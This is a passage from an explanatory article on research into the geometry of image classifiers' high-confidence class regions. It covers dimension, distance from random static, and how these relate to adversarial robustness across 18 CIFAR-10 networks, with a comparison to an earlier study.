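That comparison casts doubt on how well the samples represent the class region. Every search starts from static and stops as soon as the network is confident enough. In an ordinary network the search does not have to go far, so the finished samples are spread out almost exactly as the static was. They come from the edge of the region nearest to static. An ordinary network is also confident about most real cat photographs, but such a search would almost never produce one. The high measured dimension may therefore be a result of the region's closeness to static, not the cause of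 it.

Salvatore and colleagues measured this closeness directly, so it does not depend on the inference. They also ran the search from photographs of other objects towards the class "truck". The distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from static, and networks with larger distances from static also had larger distances from photographs.

### Close, but hard to hit

Even if every image is close to the "cat" region, random noise rarely makes a classifier label a photograph "cat", because a region can be close to an image and still occupy very little of the space around it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the √d law implies that noise ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary almost never crosses that boundary, although half of all space can lie behind it.

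A region with a high dimension can still be hard to hit at random. Shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1 per cent removes practically all of its volume, though the smaller ball still has 3,072 dimensions. The ten regions where a CIFAR-10 network gives one class a probability above 90 per cent cannot overlap, because no image can have a probability that high for two classes at once. On average, each region can therefore occupy at most a tenth of image space.

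By the concentration-of-measure argument used in the 2018 theorems, any region that fills a tenth of the cube is within a distance of about 0.51 of at least half of all possible images. This distance depends on the region's volume, not on the cube's dimension. The guarantee covers typical points of the cube, which look like static, but not photographs, which are far from typical.

### Eighteen networks compared

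Salvatore and colleagues tested their explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from zero to over 70 per cent. More robust networks had class regions that were lower in dimension and farther from random static. The squared distance rose from almost zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest, which is a distance of about 24. Several ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

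Even in the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, against about 10 for real photographs. But in one of these networks, which had 71 per cent accuracy under attack, samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" resembled those animals, and the participation ratios of the three regions were 140, 133 and 80. Samples from regions of much higher dimension looked like noise.

The correlation is weaker evidence of cause than it appears, because the dimension and the distance come from the same searches. If a network's class region is far from random static, each search has to make larger changes, which can concentrate the samples in fewer directions. The method itself therefore creates some link between distance and dimension.

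The 90 per cent threshold is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. An ordinary network is often at least 95 per cent confident about a test image it classifies correctly, but a robust one is typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident. For the robust networks, the region therefore excludes typical photographs of its own class, and a search has to go further to reach it. For some robust networks, the search also had to be modified with momentum or added noise, and it failed for two combinations of network and class.

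Adversarial training could cause both the robustness and the lower dimension, since it directly pushes the boundary away from the training images and might reduce the dimension as a side effect. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions. A better test would be to train a network to do so without adversarial examples and then see whether it resists attack. One network in the comparison already suggests that robustness does not depend on dimension alone. It classified 43 per cent of images correctly under attack, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

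An earlier study found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through image space, each passing through a training image from another class, and searched them for images that the network would confidently assign to a target class. The fewer dimensions a slice needs for the search to succeed, the higher the dimension of the class region. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every class region had a measured dimension above 3,000. This measure does account for a region's size relative to its distance from the starting image.

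Fort and colleagues found that class regions had higher dimension in more accurate networks and in those that coped better with corrupted images. Coping with corrupted images differs from resisting attacks, so both trends could be real, but a lower dimension cannot then be a general sign of robustness.
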